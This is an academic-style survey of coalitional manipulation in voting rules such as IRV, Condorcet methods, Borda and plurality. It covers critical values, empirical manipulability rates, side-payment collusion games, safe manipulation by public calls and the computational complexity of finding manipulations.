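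In Durand's model, candidate A ranks first among any k candidates that include A on a share θ + (1−θ)/k of the ballots. This is more than 1/k whenever θ is above zero, so even slight agreement among voters makes large IRV elections safe from manipulation by coalitions.

In the 100-voter election, 45 voters rank A>B>C, 35 rank B>C>A and 20 rank C>B>A. B is the Condorcet winner and has just over a third of the first places, which makes B a super Condorcet winner, so no coalition can manipulate IRV there. IRV can also resist manipulation when the winner is not a super Condorcet winner. If two of B's supporters had ranked A>B>C instead, B would have had only 33 first places and lost the property, but IRV would still have elected B, and no coalition could have changed that.

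### Three stronger kinds of Condorcet winner

Condorcet rules, which always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, can be manipulated in a different way. *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2016) gives an example with three voters who rank A>C>B, B>C>A and C>A>B. C is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports A>B>C instead, B beats C, C beats A and A beats B, each by two to one. There is then no Condorcet winner, and a rule that elects A in this case gives the first voter their favourite.

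To unseat a Condorcet winner A in favour of B, then, the coalition has to make A lose to some other candidate C. Its members already prefer B to A, so they cannot improve B's result against A, but they can all rank C above A. Only voters who truly rank A above both B and C will then support A against C. The size of this group determines how far the coalition can reduce A's support against C, and Durand's three properties set different standards for it. A must meet each standard for every choice of B and C.

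Candidate A is a resistant Condorcet winner if, for every two rivals B and C, more than half of all voters prefer A to both. A coalition that wants to elect B instead of A contains none of these voters, so A still beats every rival head to head however the coalition votes. Durand and colleagues proved that a candidate is a resistant Condorcet winner exactly when every Condorcet rule elects that candidate and none of those rules is manipulable in that profile.

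A is a pair-safe Condorcet winner if, for any two rivals B and C, more voters prefer A to both B and C than prefer B to A. Under maximin, voters who prefer B to A then cannot make B win by misreporting their preferences, because A's score stays above the number of voters who prefer B to A and B's score cannot exceed that number. The same condition also protects A under ranked pairs, Schulze and Young.

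The set-safe Condorcet winner lies between the two. The coalition may be able to make A lose to several candidates, but A's margin over B must be greater than the sum of these possible losses. Each margin or loss is the number of votes above or below half. Durand showed that this condition protects Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny from manipulation by coalitions.

In his model, a random voter ranks A above both B and C with probability one-third, so the group's share of the electorate is θ + (1−θ)/3. The table shows the results of the three tests for a large electorate with five candidates. All figures outside the last column are percentages of the electorate.

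| θ | Rank A above B and C | Prefer B to A | A's margin over B | Possible losses to C, D and E combined | Strongest property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 30 | Condorcet winner |
| 16 | 44 | 42 | 8 | 18 | Pair-safe |
| 22 | 48 | 39 | 11 | 6 | Set-safe |
| 28 | 52 | 36 | 14 | 0 | Resistant |

The properties begin to hold at the critical values θ = 1/7 for maximin, 1/5 for Baldwin and 1/4 for Black. Only the second depends on the number of candidates, because each additional rival gives the coalition another chance to inflict a loss on A.

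Dodgson's rule has the same critical value as Baldwin's, but a set-safe winner does not always protect it from manipulation. Moving a candidate up a ballot may require swaps with candidates it already beats, which add to the swap count without improving any pairwise result.

In the 100-voter election, only 35 voters rank B above both A and C, fewer than the 45 who prefer A to B, so B is not even pair-safe. But no coalition can manipulate maximin in this election. A's supporters can make B lose to C, but C also beats A, so C, their least preferred candidate, would win.

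### Tests on film ratings and public elections

Durand tested the predictions on two collections of real preferences. The Netflix data come from users' ratings of films, which serve as the candidates, and the FairVote data come from American elections held under IRV. Durand made several copies of each profile, using random noise to order candidates whom a voter had rated equally or had not ranked. The profiles have 3 to 11 candidates and 1,000 to almost 300,000 voters.

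| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Original profiles | 2,243 | 162 |
| Profiles after adding noise | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| With a super Condorcet winner | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| With a resistant Condorcet winner | 7% | 41% |
| In which no coalition can manipulate IRV | 95.9% | 96.3% |

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) is manipulable in at most 4.1% of the Netflix profiles and 3.7% of the FairVote profiles. A Super Condorcet winner exists in 98% of the Netflix profiles where no coalition can manipulate IRV, and in over 99% of such FairVote profiles. With 11 candidates, the Netflix rate stays below 12%.

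Black's rule is close to the most manipulable a Condorcet rule can be, because coalitions can change its winner in most profiles without a resistant Condorcet winner. Such profiles make up 93% of the Netflix profiles and 59% of the FairVote ones. Manipulation rates are generally lower in the FairVote data, partly because a candidate has a majority of first places in 37% of its profiles, compared with 5% of the Netflix profiles.

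Among profiles with at least five candidates, Durand's software most often failed to determine whether a coalition could change the winner under Dodgson (about 5% in both collections) and Copeland (4% in the FairVote data).

Rules grouped together in the table of critical values also have similar rates in these data. With at least five candidates, the rates for maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young are within half a percentage point of each other. The same is true of Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny and Dodgson, excluding Dodgson's undecided cases. Black, Slater and Copeland differ by at most one point in the Netflix data and by up to four in the FairVote data.

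With five candidates, ordering the rules by critical value gives nearly the same result as ordering them by manipulability rate in both collections, although the absolute rates differ greatly. The model also predicts most of the changes as the number of candidates grows. In the Netflix data, plurality with runoff starts out as manipulable as IRV and becomes more manipulable than maximin between seven and eight candidates, slightly earlier than predicted. This is good evidence for the model, since Durand did not fit any parameters to the data.

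The predictions are less accurate for rules that depend on the lower places on the ballot. Coombs is manipulable more often than predicted for every number of candidates. Bucklin is manipulable more often than predicted with three candidates and less often with more. Veto and Kim–Roush have almost identical rates in the data, despite their different critical values, and both rates are lower than predicted when there are few candidates.

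Durand attributes these errors to the reference ranking. In the model, A gets more first places than B but no fewer last places, because only the candidate at the bottom of the reference ranking gets extra last places. The reference voters also all put B second, which distorts Bucklin's count of second places. He suggests trying models in which rankings are less common the more they differ from the reference ranking.

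The FairVote sample is also effectively smaller than its 10,044 profiles suggest, because they are variants of 162 elections. Many voters ranked only a few candidates, and the rest of their rankings were filled in with random noise. These voters also knew that IRV would count their ballots, so some may have voted strategically. The Netflix users had no election to influence, but their preferences were about films rather than political candidates. Agreement between two such different sources is stronger evidence than either source alone.

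### Adding a Condorcet test to a rule

Black's rule first elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise uses Borda. Durand and colleagues showed that adding this first step to a rule never makes a non-manipulable profile manipulable, provided that under the original rule any majority that knows the other ballots can elect any candidate it likes.

The proof starts with a profile in which the original rule elects A and is not manipulable. No majority prefers another candidate to A, because such a majority could elect that candidate. So no candidate except A can be the Condorcet winner, and the amended rule also elects A.

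Suppose some coalition could replace A with B under the amended rule. At most half the voters prefer B to A, and the outsiders don't change their ballots, so B still doesn't beat A after the coalition changes its ballots. B is therefore not a Condorcet winner and must win under the original rule. But then the coalition could manipulate the original rule, which contradicts the starting assumption.

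Veto is an exception among the common rules because a majority coalition can't always elect the candidate it wants. If 49 of 100 voters rank candidate T last and T has two rivals, the other 51 voters can't elect T. They would have to give each rival at least 49 last places, which takes 98 ballots.

Durand and his co-authors also proved that the extra step strictly reduces the set of manipulable profiles for plurality, plurality with runoff, IRV, Borda, Bucklin and Coombs. Each of these rules sometimes fails to elect a resistant Condorcet winner. When this happens, a majority prefers that candidate to the actual winner and can manipulate the original rule. The amended rule elects the resistant Condorcet winner, and no coalition can change the result.

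Adding one voter who ranks C>B>A to the 100-voter election, for a total of 101, shows how much the extra step can help. Under plurality, A wins with 45 votes, but the 21 supporters of C can elect B instead. With the extra step, B wins on truthful ballots. A's 45 supporters can make B lose to C, but they cannot elect A. B and C each beat A by 56 to 45, and with an odd number of voters one of them must beat the other, so one is always the Condorcet winner. C's 21 supporters can stop B from being the Condorcet winner by ranking A above B, but plurality then elects A.

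A community can therefore elect Condorcet winners without accepting more opportunities for manipulation. But the theorem compares each rule only with its own amended version, so it doesn't imply that every Condorcet rule is safer than IRV. Maximin and Copeland always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, yet they are more exposed to manipulation than IRV.

### Limits of the comparison

*New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems on artificial populations. IRV and its variants were generally the most resistant to manipulation, but apparently not when preferences were single-peaked.

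This can happen in a left-to-right election with a weak centrist. Suppose 40 voters rank A>B>C, 12 rank B>A>C, 13 rank B>C>A and 35 rank C>B>A. B is the centrist and the Condorcet winner but has only 25 first places, so IRV eliminates B, and A beats C by 52 to 48. If six of C's supporters rank B first, IRV eliminates C instead, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Under maximin, B wins on truthful ballots, and neither A's supporters nor C's can get a winner they prefer by misreporting.

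IRV also violates monotonicity, since moving a candidate up on some ballots can make that candidate lose. Suppose 49 voters rank A>B>C, 25 rank B>C>A and 26 rank C>A>B. IRV removes B, and C beats A by 51 to 49. If ten of A's supporters rank A last by voting B>C>A, IRV removes C, and A wins by 65 to 35. The low rates for IRV already include such manipulations, but some people may object to a rule that allows them. Maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze are monotonic, and they have the lowest critical values after IRV when there are nine or more candidates.

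The political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki instead measured how much an individual voter can expect to gain by voting strategically. They summarise the work in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, a post on the *Journal of Politics* blog. Using 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters in total, they compared each voter's expected utility from the best ballot with that from the truthful one, under various assumptions about how well voters can predict the result and how many others vote strategically.

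When voters can predict the result fairly precisely and few others are strategic, the average gain from voting strategically is about five times as high under plurality as under IRV. The difference is larger when voters are less certain and strategic voting is more widespread. But when voters have precise information and everyone else votes sincerely, the share of voters who can gain is higher on average under IRV. Eggers and Nowacki therefore support the view that IRV gives less reason to vote strategically, but they also show that the rule with the smaller average gain can give more voters an opportunity to gain.

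The manipulability rate counts all opportunities equally. It includes cases where the coalition elects a Condorcet winner whom the rule had passed over, such as B in the 100-voter plurality contest. It also includes cases that need very large coalitions. In the model with five candidates and θ at 20%, plurality is almost always manipulable, but B trails A by a fifth of the electorate, so more than a fifth of all voters must switch to B.

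The rate also assumes that voters outside the coalition vote truthfully. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy note that allowing for their reactions can considerably change both the rates and how the rules rank.

The difficulty of coordinating also varies between rules. In a simple strategy, coalition members either all cast the same ballot or each rank the target candidate first and the current winner last, leaving the other candidates in their true order. In the FairVote data, a simple strategy was enough whenever a coalition could manipulate plurality, Borda or maximin. For IRV, plurality with runoff and veto, simple strategies failed in more than three-quarters of the manipulable profiles, where members would have needed a more complicated plan.

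## How a coalition forms and holds together

Two models describe how a coalition might form, which manipulability rates do not show. In the first, voters who can already communicate bargain over a joint plan and pay reluctant members to take part. In the second, one voter publicly announces a false ballot, and an unknown number of voters with the same ranking copy it.

### Voters who can pay each other

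Bachrach and colleagues call the voters who can communicate and vote jointly colluders. Each colluder i gives every candidate c a utility uᵢ(c), a non-negative amount of a shared currency. Colluders can commit to paying one another, and everyone knows everyone's preferences.

A candidate is feasible for a group S of colluders if S has ballots that elect that candidate while everyone else, including the remaining colluders, votes truthfully. The truthful winner w is always feasible, because the members of S can simply vote truthfully too. The group's best choice, opt(S), is the feasible candidate with the highest total utility for its members, with a fixed method for breaking ties. The value of the group is its total gain over the truthful result:

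v(S) = Σ uᵢ(opt(S)) − Σ uᵢ(w), summing over the members i of S.

If v(S) is positive, the members who gain can compensate those who lose and still have something left.

In one of Bachrach and colleagues' examples, five outsiders vote under plurality, one for A, two for B and two for C, and ties go to the earlier letter. The two colluders have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
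| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When everyone votes truthfully, C wins with three votes. Voter 1 cannot elect A alone, but can vote for B, who then ties with C and wins alphabetically, so v({1}) = 2. Voter 2's favourite candidate already wins, so v({2}) = 0. If both vote for A, A wins with three votes, against two each for B and C. Their total utility rises from 2 to 4, so v({1, 2}) = 2.

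When voter 2 joins, the coalition therefore switches its support from B to A, but its value stays the same. Voter 1 gets one more unit of utility from A than from B, but has to pay exactly one unit to voter 2, who prefers C to A. Voter 2 is what game theorists call a dummy, a player who never changes the value of any coalition by joining it, yet voter 2's vote determines who wins here.

The example also shows a weakness in how the model measures gains. The model calculates voter 2's compensation from the truthful result, C. But if voter 2 refuses to cooperate, voter 1 will elect B, whom voter 2 likes least. Voter 2 would therefore do better to help elect A without compensation than to stay out of the coalition. The value function does not account for this threat because it assumes that colluders outside a coalition vote truthfully.

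### Why a larger coalition can be worth less

In the 100-voter plurality election, where A leads B by 45 votes to 35, suppose again that each supporter of C would pay $10 to have B instead of A and that one supporter of A would need $50 to accept the change. The value of a coalition depends on its members as follows:

| Supporters of C | Supporters of A | Votes for A and B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
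| 10 | 0 | 45 and 45, A wins the tie | $0 |
| 10 | 1 | 44 and 46 | $50 |
| 11 | 0 | 45 and 46 | $110 |
| 11 | 1 | 44 and 47 | $60 |

Ten supporters of C need another vote to elect B, so they benefit from paying the supporter of A to join. Eleven supporters of C can elect B by themselves, so adding the supporter of A, who dislikes that result, would only give them a loss to cover. The supporter of A would still join for more than $50, but the others have no reason to offer it.

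Some recruits raise a coalition's value without contributing anything. Bachrach and colleagues describe an election in which outsiders give A ten votes and C eight, and four colluders rank B>C>A. Any three of them can elect C by voting for C. If the fourth joins as a free rider, the coalition's value rises because the fourth also prefers C to A, but nobody has to vote differently.

### Dividing the gain

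A coalition must also divide its gain in a way its members accept. An outcome of the game divides the value of the group of all colluders among its members, giving nobody a negative amount. The outcome is stable if every smaller group receives at least as much in total as it could gain by acting alone. The core is the set of all stable outcomes.

If only 11 of C's 20 supporters collude, every division of their $110 is stable, because no ten of them can change the result. If all 20 collude, the total is $200, but any 19 of them could gain $190 without the last one. Nobody can then receive more than $10, so the only stable division gives everyone exactly $10, and members whose votes are unnecessary can't be made to pay for the others' help.

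The core can be empty. If the colluders are 11 supporters of C and one supporter of A, they have only $60 to share, while the 11 could gain $110 without the twelfth. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) traces the cost of stability, the smallest outside subsidy that would make a stable outcome possible, to a 2009 paper by Bachrach and others. In this example, the cost of stability is $50. In practice nobody would pay it, since the 11 can leave out the supporter of A. An empty core in this model may therefore mean only that the full group of colluders is the wrong group to consider.

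The Shapley value measures each player's power, not the stability of a coalition. It is the average amount a player adds to a coalition's value when the players join one by one in random order. The supporter of A adds nothing if eight or fewer of the 11 supporters of C have already joined. Joining after nine adds $40, because the ten voters can then elect B by 45 to 44 for a total gain of $90 − $50. Joining after ten adds $50, and joining after all 11 subtracts $50. The 12 positions are equally likely, so the average is $40/12, or about $3.33. Because a player can add value to some coalitions and subtract it from others, a player with a Shapley value of zero is not necessarily a dummy.

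### The computations behind the bargain

v(S) is easy to compute exactly when it is easy to determine whether a coalition can elect a given target, so the earlier results on computing ballots also apply to this model.

If the cheapest bribery is easy to find, so is the most valuable coalition, because the colluders who gain from a new winner can pool their gains and bribe those who lose. If the colluders are nine supporters of C and the supporter of A, the pool for electing B is $90, the cheapest successful bribery costs $50, and the coalition is worth $40. Repeating this calculation for every candidate finds the most valuable coalition.

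Choosing the ballots that elect a given candidate is trivial under plurality. Determining whether any coalition would choose to support that candidate is harder, because a group that could profit from electing B might profit more from electing D. Bachrach and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even under plurality with five candidates. Identifying a dummy, a player who never changes which candidate a coalition supports, is just as hard.

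The proof for five candidates relies on utilities with very many digits, like the weights in the PARTITION proofs. When the number of candidates is fixed, Bachrach and colleagues' algorithms for these problems, and for the Shapley value, run in time polynomial in the numerical values of the utilities. Sums of money that voters might actually pay each other are small enough for these algorithms, so the proof offers little protection when there are few candidates. When the number of candidates is unlimited, finding a coalition for a given candidate and identifying a dummy stay hard even if all the utilities are small.

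Testing whether an agreement is in the core is another bribery problem. A breakaway group has to give each recruit at least what the current agreement provides, plus compensation for any loss from the change of winner. The test is therefore easy for every rule under which priced bribery is easy. It is NP-hard for plurality with weighted votes, and for every rule under which electing a target candidate is NP-hard with at least two outsiders. Under these rules, colluders may know exactly how to vote but be unable to work out whether some of them would do better by breaking away.

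### Whether the payments are realistic

The model assumes that voters measure their preferences in a common currency and keep their promises. Paying for votes is illegal in most public elections, and a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted.

A coalition can get around the secret ballot by making payment depend on the result. Suppose nine supporters of C promise the supporter of A $60 if B wins. With all ten votes, B wins by 45 to 44, but if any member votes truthfully, A wins. The supporter of A therefore does better by voting for B and collecting $60 than by keeping A, which is worth $50. Each of the nine contributes about $6.67 for a gain of $10, so they also have a reason to comply. This works only because every vote is decisive. If two more supporters of C vote for B as a precaution, B wins and the $60 is due however the supporter of A votes. A coalition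 that is unsure of the count would want these extra votes, but they make its promises less effective.

Outsiders can also make payments. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023), voters promise each other payments that are owed only if a given outcome wins. In one example, two voters have a combined surplus of 10 from a reform and must promise 4 of it to the other two, who could otherwise gain that much by forming a coalition to block the reform. The price of a coalition therefore depends on what its members could get elsewhere, as well as on how much they dislike the new winner.

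Bachrach and colleagues leave open what happens if payments are impossible. Without them, the ten-member coalition above could not form, because the supporter of A would lose by joining. The 11 supporters of C would be unaffected, since each gains from B's victory without payment. Payments therefore matter most when the voters who want a change are too few to bring it about. Legislators who trade favours or shareholders who can sign contracts fit the model better than a large public electorate does.

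### One announced ballot and an unknown number of followers

Slinko finds it more realistic to assume that a voter in a large electorate can send one message to everybody, for example through the media, but cannot send separate instructions to many individuals. A public figure calls on supporters to vote in a certain way without knowing how many will do so. Some won't hear the call, and others will think it wrong to vote strategically.

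*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) considers only followers who have exactly the same ranking as the caller. Voters with different rankings may have to negotiate as well as coordinate. In one of Slinko and White's examples, four voters rank A>B>C, B>A>C, C>A>B and C>B>A under plurality, and ties go to the earlier letter. C wins on truthful ballots. The first voter could elect B by voting for B, and the second could elect A by voting for A, so each would rather the other misreport. If both do, they exchange votes and C still wins.

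When the followers share one ranking, the only uncertainty is how many there will be. Let f(x) be the winner when x of these voters cast the announced false ballot and everyone else votes truthfully. The false ballot is a safe manipulation if, by these voters' true ranking, f(x) is better than f(0) for some x and never worse. If some number of followers helps, a call to cast the false ballot overshoots when a larger number does harm and undershoots when a smaller number does harm. "Safe" has a different meaning in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, where the risk comes from not knowing how the other voters will vote.

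### Too many followers

Suppose 100 voters use the Borda rule, and their true rankings are as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A>B>C |
| 10 | B>A>C |
| 22 | B>C>A |
| 18 | C>A>B |
| 10 | C>B>A |

On truthful ballots, B wins with 114 points, against 108 for A and 78 for C. One voter who ranks A>B>C asks the other 39 with that ranking to vote A>C>B. Each voter who switches moves one point from B to C.

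| Voters who switch | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 114 | 78 | B |
| 7 | 108 | 107 | 85 | A |
| 29 | 108 | 85 | 107 | A |
| 31 | 108 | 83 | 109 | C |
| 40 | 108 | 74 | 118 | C |

If 7 to 29 voters switch, A wins outright. If 6 or 30 switch, A ties for first and wins the alphabetical tie-break. If 31 or more switch, C wins, which is the worst result for everyone who answered the call. The caller would therefore get a good result if half the group responded but a bad one if everyone did.

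The 18 voters who rank C>A>B can safely vote A>C>B instead, because B is already their last choice and they can't make matters worse. If at least seven of them do so, A beats B outright. Slinko and White call this kind of manipulation an escape. If all 18 take part, A has 126 points and C only 60, so A wins however many of the 40 voters also switch.

Even a safe call may have an ideal number of followers. In the earlier IRV example with 49 voters who rank A>B>C, 25 who rank B>C>A and 26 who rank C>A>B, C wins on truthful ballots. If between two and 22 of A's supporters vote B>C>A, IRV removes C, and A wins. If 24 or more do so, IRV removes A, and B wins. A's supporters prefer B to C, so the call is still safe, but their favourite loses if too many of them follow it.

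Slinko and White began thinking about overshooting while watching New Zealand's 2005 general election. They also cite Batto's (2008) study of Taiwan's 2004 legislative election, in which too many voters may have deserted leading candidates. Several candidates won seats in that election, so supporters of a strong candidate could try to spread their votes, which makes the study weaker evidence about elections with one winner.

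A call to vote strategically can also be safe and still fail. In the 2000 US presidential election, supporters of Ralph Nader who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush would have risked nothing by voting for Gore if Nader had no chance of winning. In Florida, 97,488 people voted for Nader, and Bush beat Gore by 537 votes.

### Too few followers

Slinko and White illustrate undershooting with a Borda election that has 41 voters and five candidates. The truthful scores are 59 for A, 102 for B, 110 for C, 30 for D and 109 for E, so C wins. Voters who rank A>B>C>D>E are asked to vote B>A>D>C>E instead. Each voter who switches adds a point to B and takes one from C, while E's score stays the same. If between two and six switch, C falls below E's 109 points but B is still behind E, so E, their last choice, wins. If eight or more switch, B wins, and they prefer B to C.

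Wilson and Reyhani's *The Probability of Safe Manipulation* proves that this cannot happen under a scoring rule with three candidates. Consider voters who rank A>B>C when B is the truthful winner. They already put A first and C last, so switching to a false ballot can't raise A's score or lower C's. If some number of followers puts C ahead of A, more followers can't reverse this. The ballot is therefore a safe manipulation exactly when A wins if all the like-minded voters switch.

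With five candidates, the same false ballot can undershoot if too few voters cast it and overshoot if too many do. Wilson and Reyhani's example has 361 voters, three for each of the 120 possible rankings and one extra voter who ranks A>B>C>D>E. The rule gives 55, 39, 33, 21 and 0 points for the five places. The three voters who rank E>C>A>B>D consider voting C>E>B>D>A. Their effect on the scores is as follows, leaving out the 10,656 points that every candidate receives from the first 360 truthful ballots.

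| Voters who switch | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 39 | 33 | 21 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 22 | 51 | 49 | 42 | −16 | B |
| 2 | −11 | 63 | 65 | 63 | −32 | C |
| 3 | −44 | 75 | 81 | 84 | −48 | D |

These voters prefer C to A, and A to both B and D. The call succeeds only if exactly two of the three respond.

### A safe manipulation exists under every non-dictatorial rule

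No reasonable rule escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by making every manipulation risk overshooting or undershooting. Slinko and White's *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable* shows that if a rule has no dictator and can elect at least three candidates, then in some profile a voter can safely announce a false ballot. Their later paper also proves that in some profile a voter can improve the result alone by casting a safe ballot.

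The 41-voter election shows how the proof deals with undershooting. If ties go to the earlier letter, E wins when two to six of the A>B>C>D>E voters switch to B>A>D>C>E, and B wins when seven or more do. Suppose instead that six of those voters truly rank B>A>D>C>E, and all the other rankings are the same. E wins on truthful ballots, but B wins if one or more of the remaining A>B>C>D>E voters switch. The risk of undershooting is gone because the first six switches, which were too few to elect B, are now sincere votes.

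Overshooting is harder to rule out. For three candidates, Slinko and White change the ballots of one group of like-minded voters at a time. Eventually, either some group can manipulate safely or the electorate has merged into two blocs, which can be treated as two voters. They then extend the result to more candidates by induction.

The theorem does not guarantee a safe manipulation in every profile that can be manipulated. Slinko gives an example with a rule that awards 3, 1 and 0 points, where 30 voters rank A>B>C, 20 rank B>A>C and 30 rank C>B>A. B wins with 120 points, against 110 for A and 90 for C. Only the 30 voters who rank A>B>C can gain from a false ballot, by voting A>C>B. If 11 to 19 of them do so, A wins, but if more than 20 do, their last choice, C, wins, so nobody has a safe manipulation.

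Wilson and Reyhani calculated how often safe manipulations are available with three candidates and a very large electorate, assuming that every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely.

| Rule | Some coalition can manipulate | Some group with one ranking can do so safely | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29% | 29% | 100% |
| 3, 1 and 0 points | 42% | 32% | 76% |
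| Borda | 50% | 35% | 69% |
| Veto | 52% | 22% | 42% |

Under plurality, the voters who need to switch rank the truthful winner last, so switching cannot give them a worse result. Under veto, the only voters who can gain by lying rank the truthful winner second. If they rank that winner last instead, they no longer vote against their least favourite candidate, who may then win. Of these four rules, veto is the most exposed when coalitions can organise freely and the least exposed when they must rely on a safe public call.

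Risk explains only part of the difference between the two columns. The first column includes coalitions of voters with different rankings, while the second includes only coalitions whose members share one ranking and cast the same false ballot. A profile can therefore be missing from the second column because changing the result takes two kinds of voters, even if neither kind would face any risk.

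### Finding a safe ballot

A public figure also has to work out which ballot to announce. In *Complexity of Safe Strategic Voting*, Hazon and Elkind distinguish between checking whether a particular ballot is safe and finding out whether a voter has any safe manipulation.

When votes are equal and the rule treats voters alike, the caller can easily check a ballot by computing the winner for each number of followers, from one up to the number of voters who share the caller's ranking. With few candidates, the caller can repeat this for every possible ballot. When votes have different weights, the result also depends on which voters follow, and there may be exponentially many combinations of followers to check.

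Hazon and Elkind showed that under k-approval, which gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates, a false ballot is a safe manipulation exactly when the result improves if every like-minded voter casts it. Each follower changes a candidate's score by the follower's full weight or not at all, so a worse candidate can't take the lead partway and lose it again before everyone has switched. This makes it fast to check whether a ballot is safe and to find a safe one, even with weighted votes. Plurality and veto are special cases of k-approval.

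Under Bucklin's rule with weighted votes, it is easy to find a safe manipulation but can be hard to check whether a particular ballot is safe. In Hazon and Elkind's proof, the ballot has no effect if the followers' total weight is below a number K, elects a better candidate if it is above K, and elects a worse one if it is exactly K. The ballot is therefore safe only if no group of members has weights that add up to K, and determining whether such a group exists is an NP-complete problem. A caller who wants a safe ballot can avoid this difficulty by choosing a different one.

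Weighted Borda is hard in both respects, even with five candidates. Hazon and Elkind left open how hard it is to find a safe ballot under Borda when votes have equal weight and there are many candidates. Ianovski, Yu and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for this in *The Complexity of Safe Manipulation under Scoring Rules*.

One of their examples shows that the method has to balance the number of followers a lie needs against the risk that too many voters follow it. In a Borda election with 20 voters, B has 35 points, A 33, and C and D 26 each. Four voters rank A>B>C>D. If they vote A>D>C>B, each takes two points from B and gives two to D. A wins if two of them do this, but if all four do, D wins with 34 points. If they vote A>C>B>D instead, each moves only one point from B to C. With all four, A wins with 33 points to B's 31 and C's 30. This smaller lie needs three followers instead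 of two for A to win outright, but it is safe because neither C nor D can win however many of the four use it.

Ranking the truthful winner lower on the ballot generally makes it easier for a candidate the caller prefers to catch up, but it also moves up some candidates the caller likes less. Ianovski and colleagues find the lowest place for the truthful winner at which the other candidates can still be arranged so that no worse candidate overtakes it, however many voters follow. If a safe manipulation exists, at least one puts the truthful winner in that place or the place just below. In the lower place, some worse candidate may overtake the truthful winner, so the ballot is safe only if a preferred candidate stays ahead of both. The method tries each preferred candidate in first place and then looks for safe places for the worse ones.

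### Followers with other rankings

Voters may follow a call from someone whose preferences differ from their own. Hazon and Elkind model this in two ways. In one, a voter may follow anyone who ranks the same set of candidates above the truthful winner, even in a different order. Any change that benefits the caller then also benefits the followers, so a ballot that is safe for the caller is safe for all of them. Under k-approval, it is still easy to check whether a ballot is safe and to find a safe one, even with weighted votes.

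The other version includes any voter who would gain by joining some group of followers. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C>D>E, E>B>A>D>C and D>A>B>C>E under plurality, and D wins ties. If they vote truthfully, A, E and D get one vote each, so D wins. The first two voters disagree on most pairs of candidates, and the first ranks the second's favourite last. But both prefer B to D, and they can elect B by both voting for B.

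This second version describes alliances of convenience better, but safety for the caller no longer implies safety for the followers. The set of possible followers is also harder to compute, because whether a voter would gain by joining depends on who else might join. Hazon and Elkind compute this set in polynomial time for plurality with equal votes. With weighted votes, it is NP-hard even to tell whether a particular voter belongs to it. Under 3-approval, checking whether a ballot is safe is hard even with equal votes.

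Voters with the same ranking may still need to coordinate even when their false ballots are safe. Slinko and White describe a hypothetical rule and two voters who rank A>B>C, each of whom has two safe false ballots, L and M. B wins if at least one of them votes truthfully. A wins if both cast L or both cast M, but C wins if one casts L and the other M. Each ballot is safe only on the assumption that nobody is using the other one. A single public call that names one ballot avoids this clash, but two public figures who appeal to the same supporters could cause it by naming different ones.

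## What a coalition must know about the other votes

A coalition that has settled its membership still has to guess how outsiders will vote. The results on computing ballots assume that the coalition knows every outside ballot. Other research assumes that the manipulators have only probabilities for those ballots, only a set of profiles they consider possible, or no information. Much of this research is about a single manipulator.

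### Probabilities for the other votes

Under some voting rules, it is NP-hard for a coalition with weighted votes to work out how to cast them, even when it knows every other ballot. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved that under these rules the problem is generally also NP-hard for a single voter with an unweighted vote who has only probabilities for the other ballots.

The proof replaces the coalition's members with voters whose ballots are random. In the earlier veto election built from the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, outsiders with a total weight of 9 rank the target T last, so six members with weights 6, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 can elect T only by giving each rival last-place votes with a total weight of exactly 10. If these six voters instead pick rankings at random, their last places can fall in 729 ways. Ten of these split the weight evenly between the rivals, so T wins with a probability of about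 1.4%. For the list 3, 3, 2, no even split exists, so the probability is zero. A fast way to tell whether T has any chance of winning would therefore solve the PARTITION problem.

The next step doubles all the weights, replaces each weighted voter with a bloc of ordinary voters who always vote alike, and adds one manipulator. This gives blocs of 12, 8, 8, 4, 4 and 4 voters, plus 18 voters who certainly rank T last. T still wins exactly when the blocs split their 40 last places evenly, because the manipulator's single ballot cannot overturn any result. So the manipulator can give T a chance of winning only if the original list can be split evenly. The result holds for Borda, veto, IRV and plurality with runoff with three candidates, and for maximin and Copeland with four.

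Even when a coalition's best ballots are obvious, it can be hard to tell whether they could succeed. In approval voting, every member should approve only the coalition's preferred candidate, T. Suppose 11 voters of weight 1 are certain to approve only T, and voters with weights 6, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 each toss a coin to decide whether to approve A or B. T wins only if the coins split the weight evenly between A and B, which happens in ten of 64 cases. For general lists of weights, it is NP-hard to tell whether T has any chance of winning.

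These proofs have little bearing on real electorates. The hard lists contain numbers with dozens of digits, and each number becomes the size of a bloc of identical voters, so the resulting elections would have more voters than there are people on Earth. The proofs also work only if the input gives each bloc's size as a number instead of listing the voters one by one.

A coalition can also estimate which ballots are most likely to elect T. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) draw many random profiles from the coalition's beliefs about the other votes, then use an optimisation program to find the ballots that elect T in the largest number of them. For scoring rules, the program only has to decide how many members rank each candidate in each place, because any consistent table of these numbers can be turned into actual ballots.

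For k-approval under impartial culture, a coalition that does not know which rival is strongest provably does best by putting its preferred candidate T in the top k on every ballot and spreading the remaining points as evenly as possible among the rivals. A fully informed coalition would instead avoid giving points to the strongest rival.

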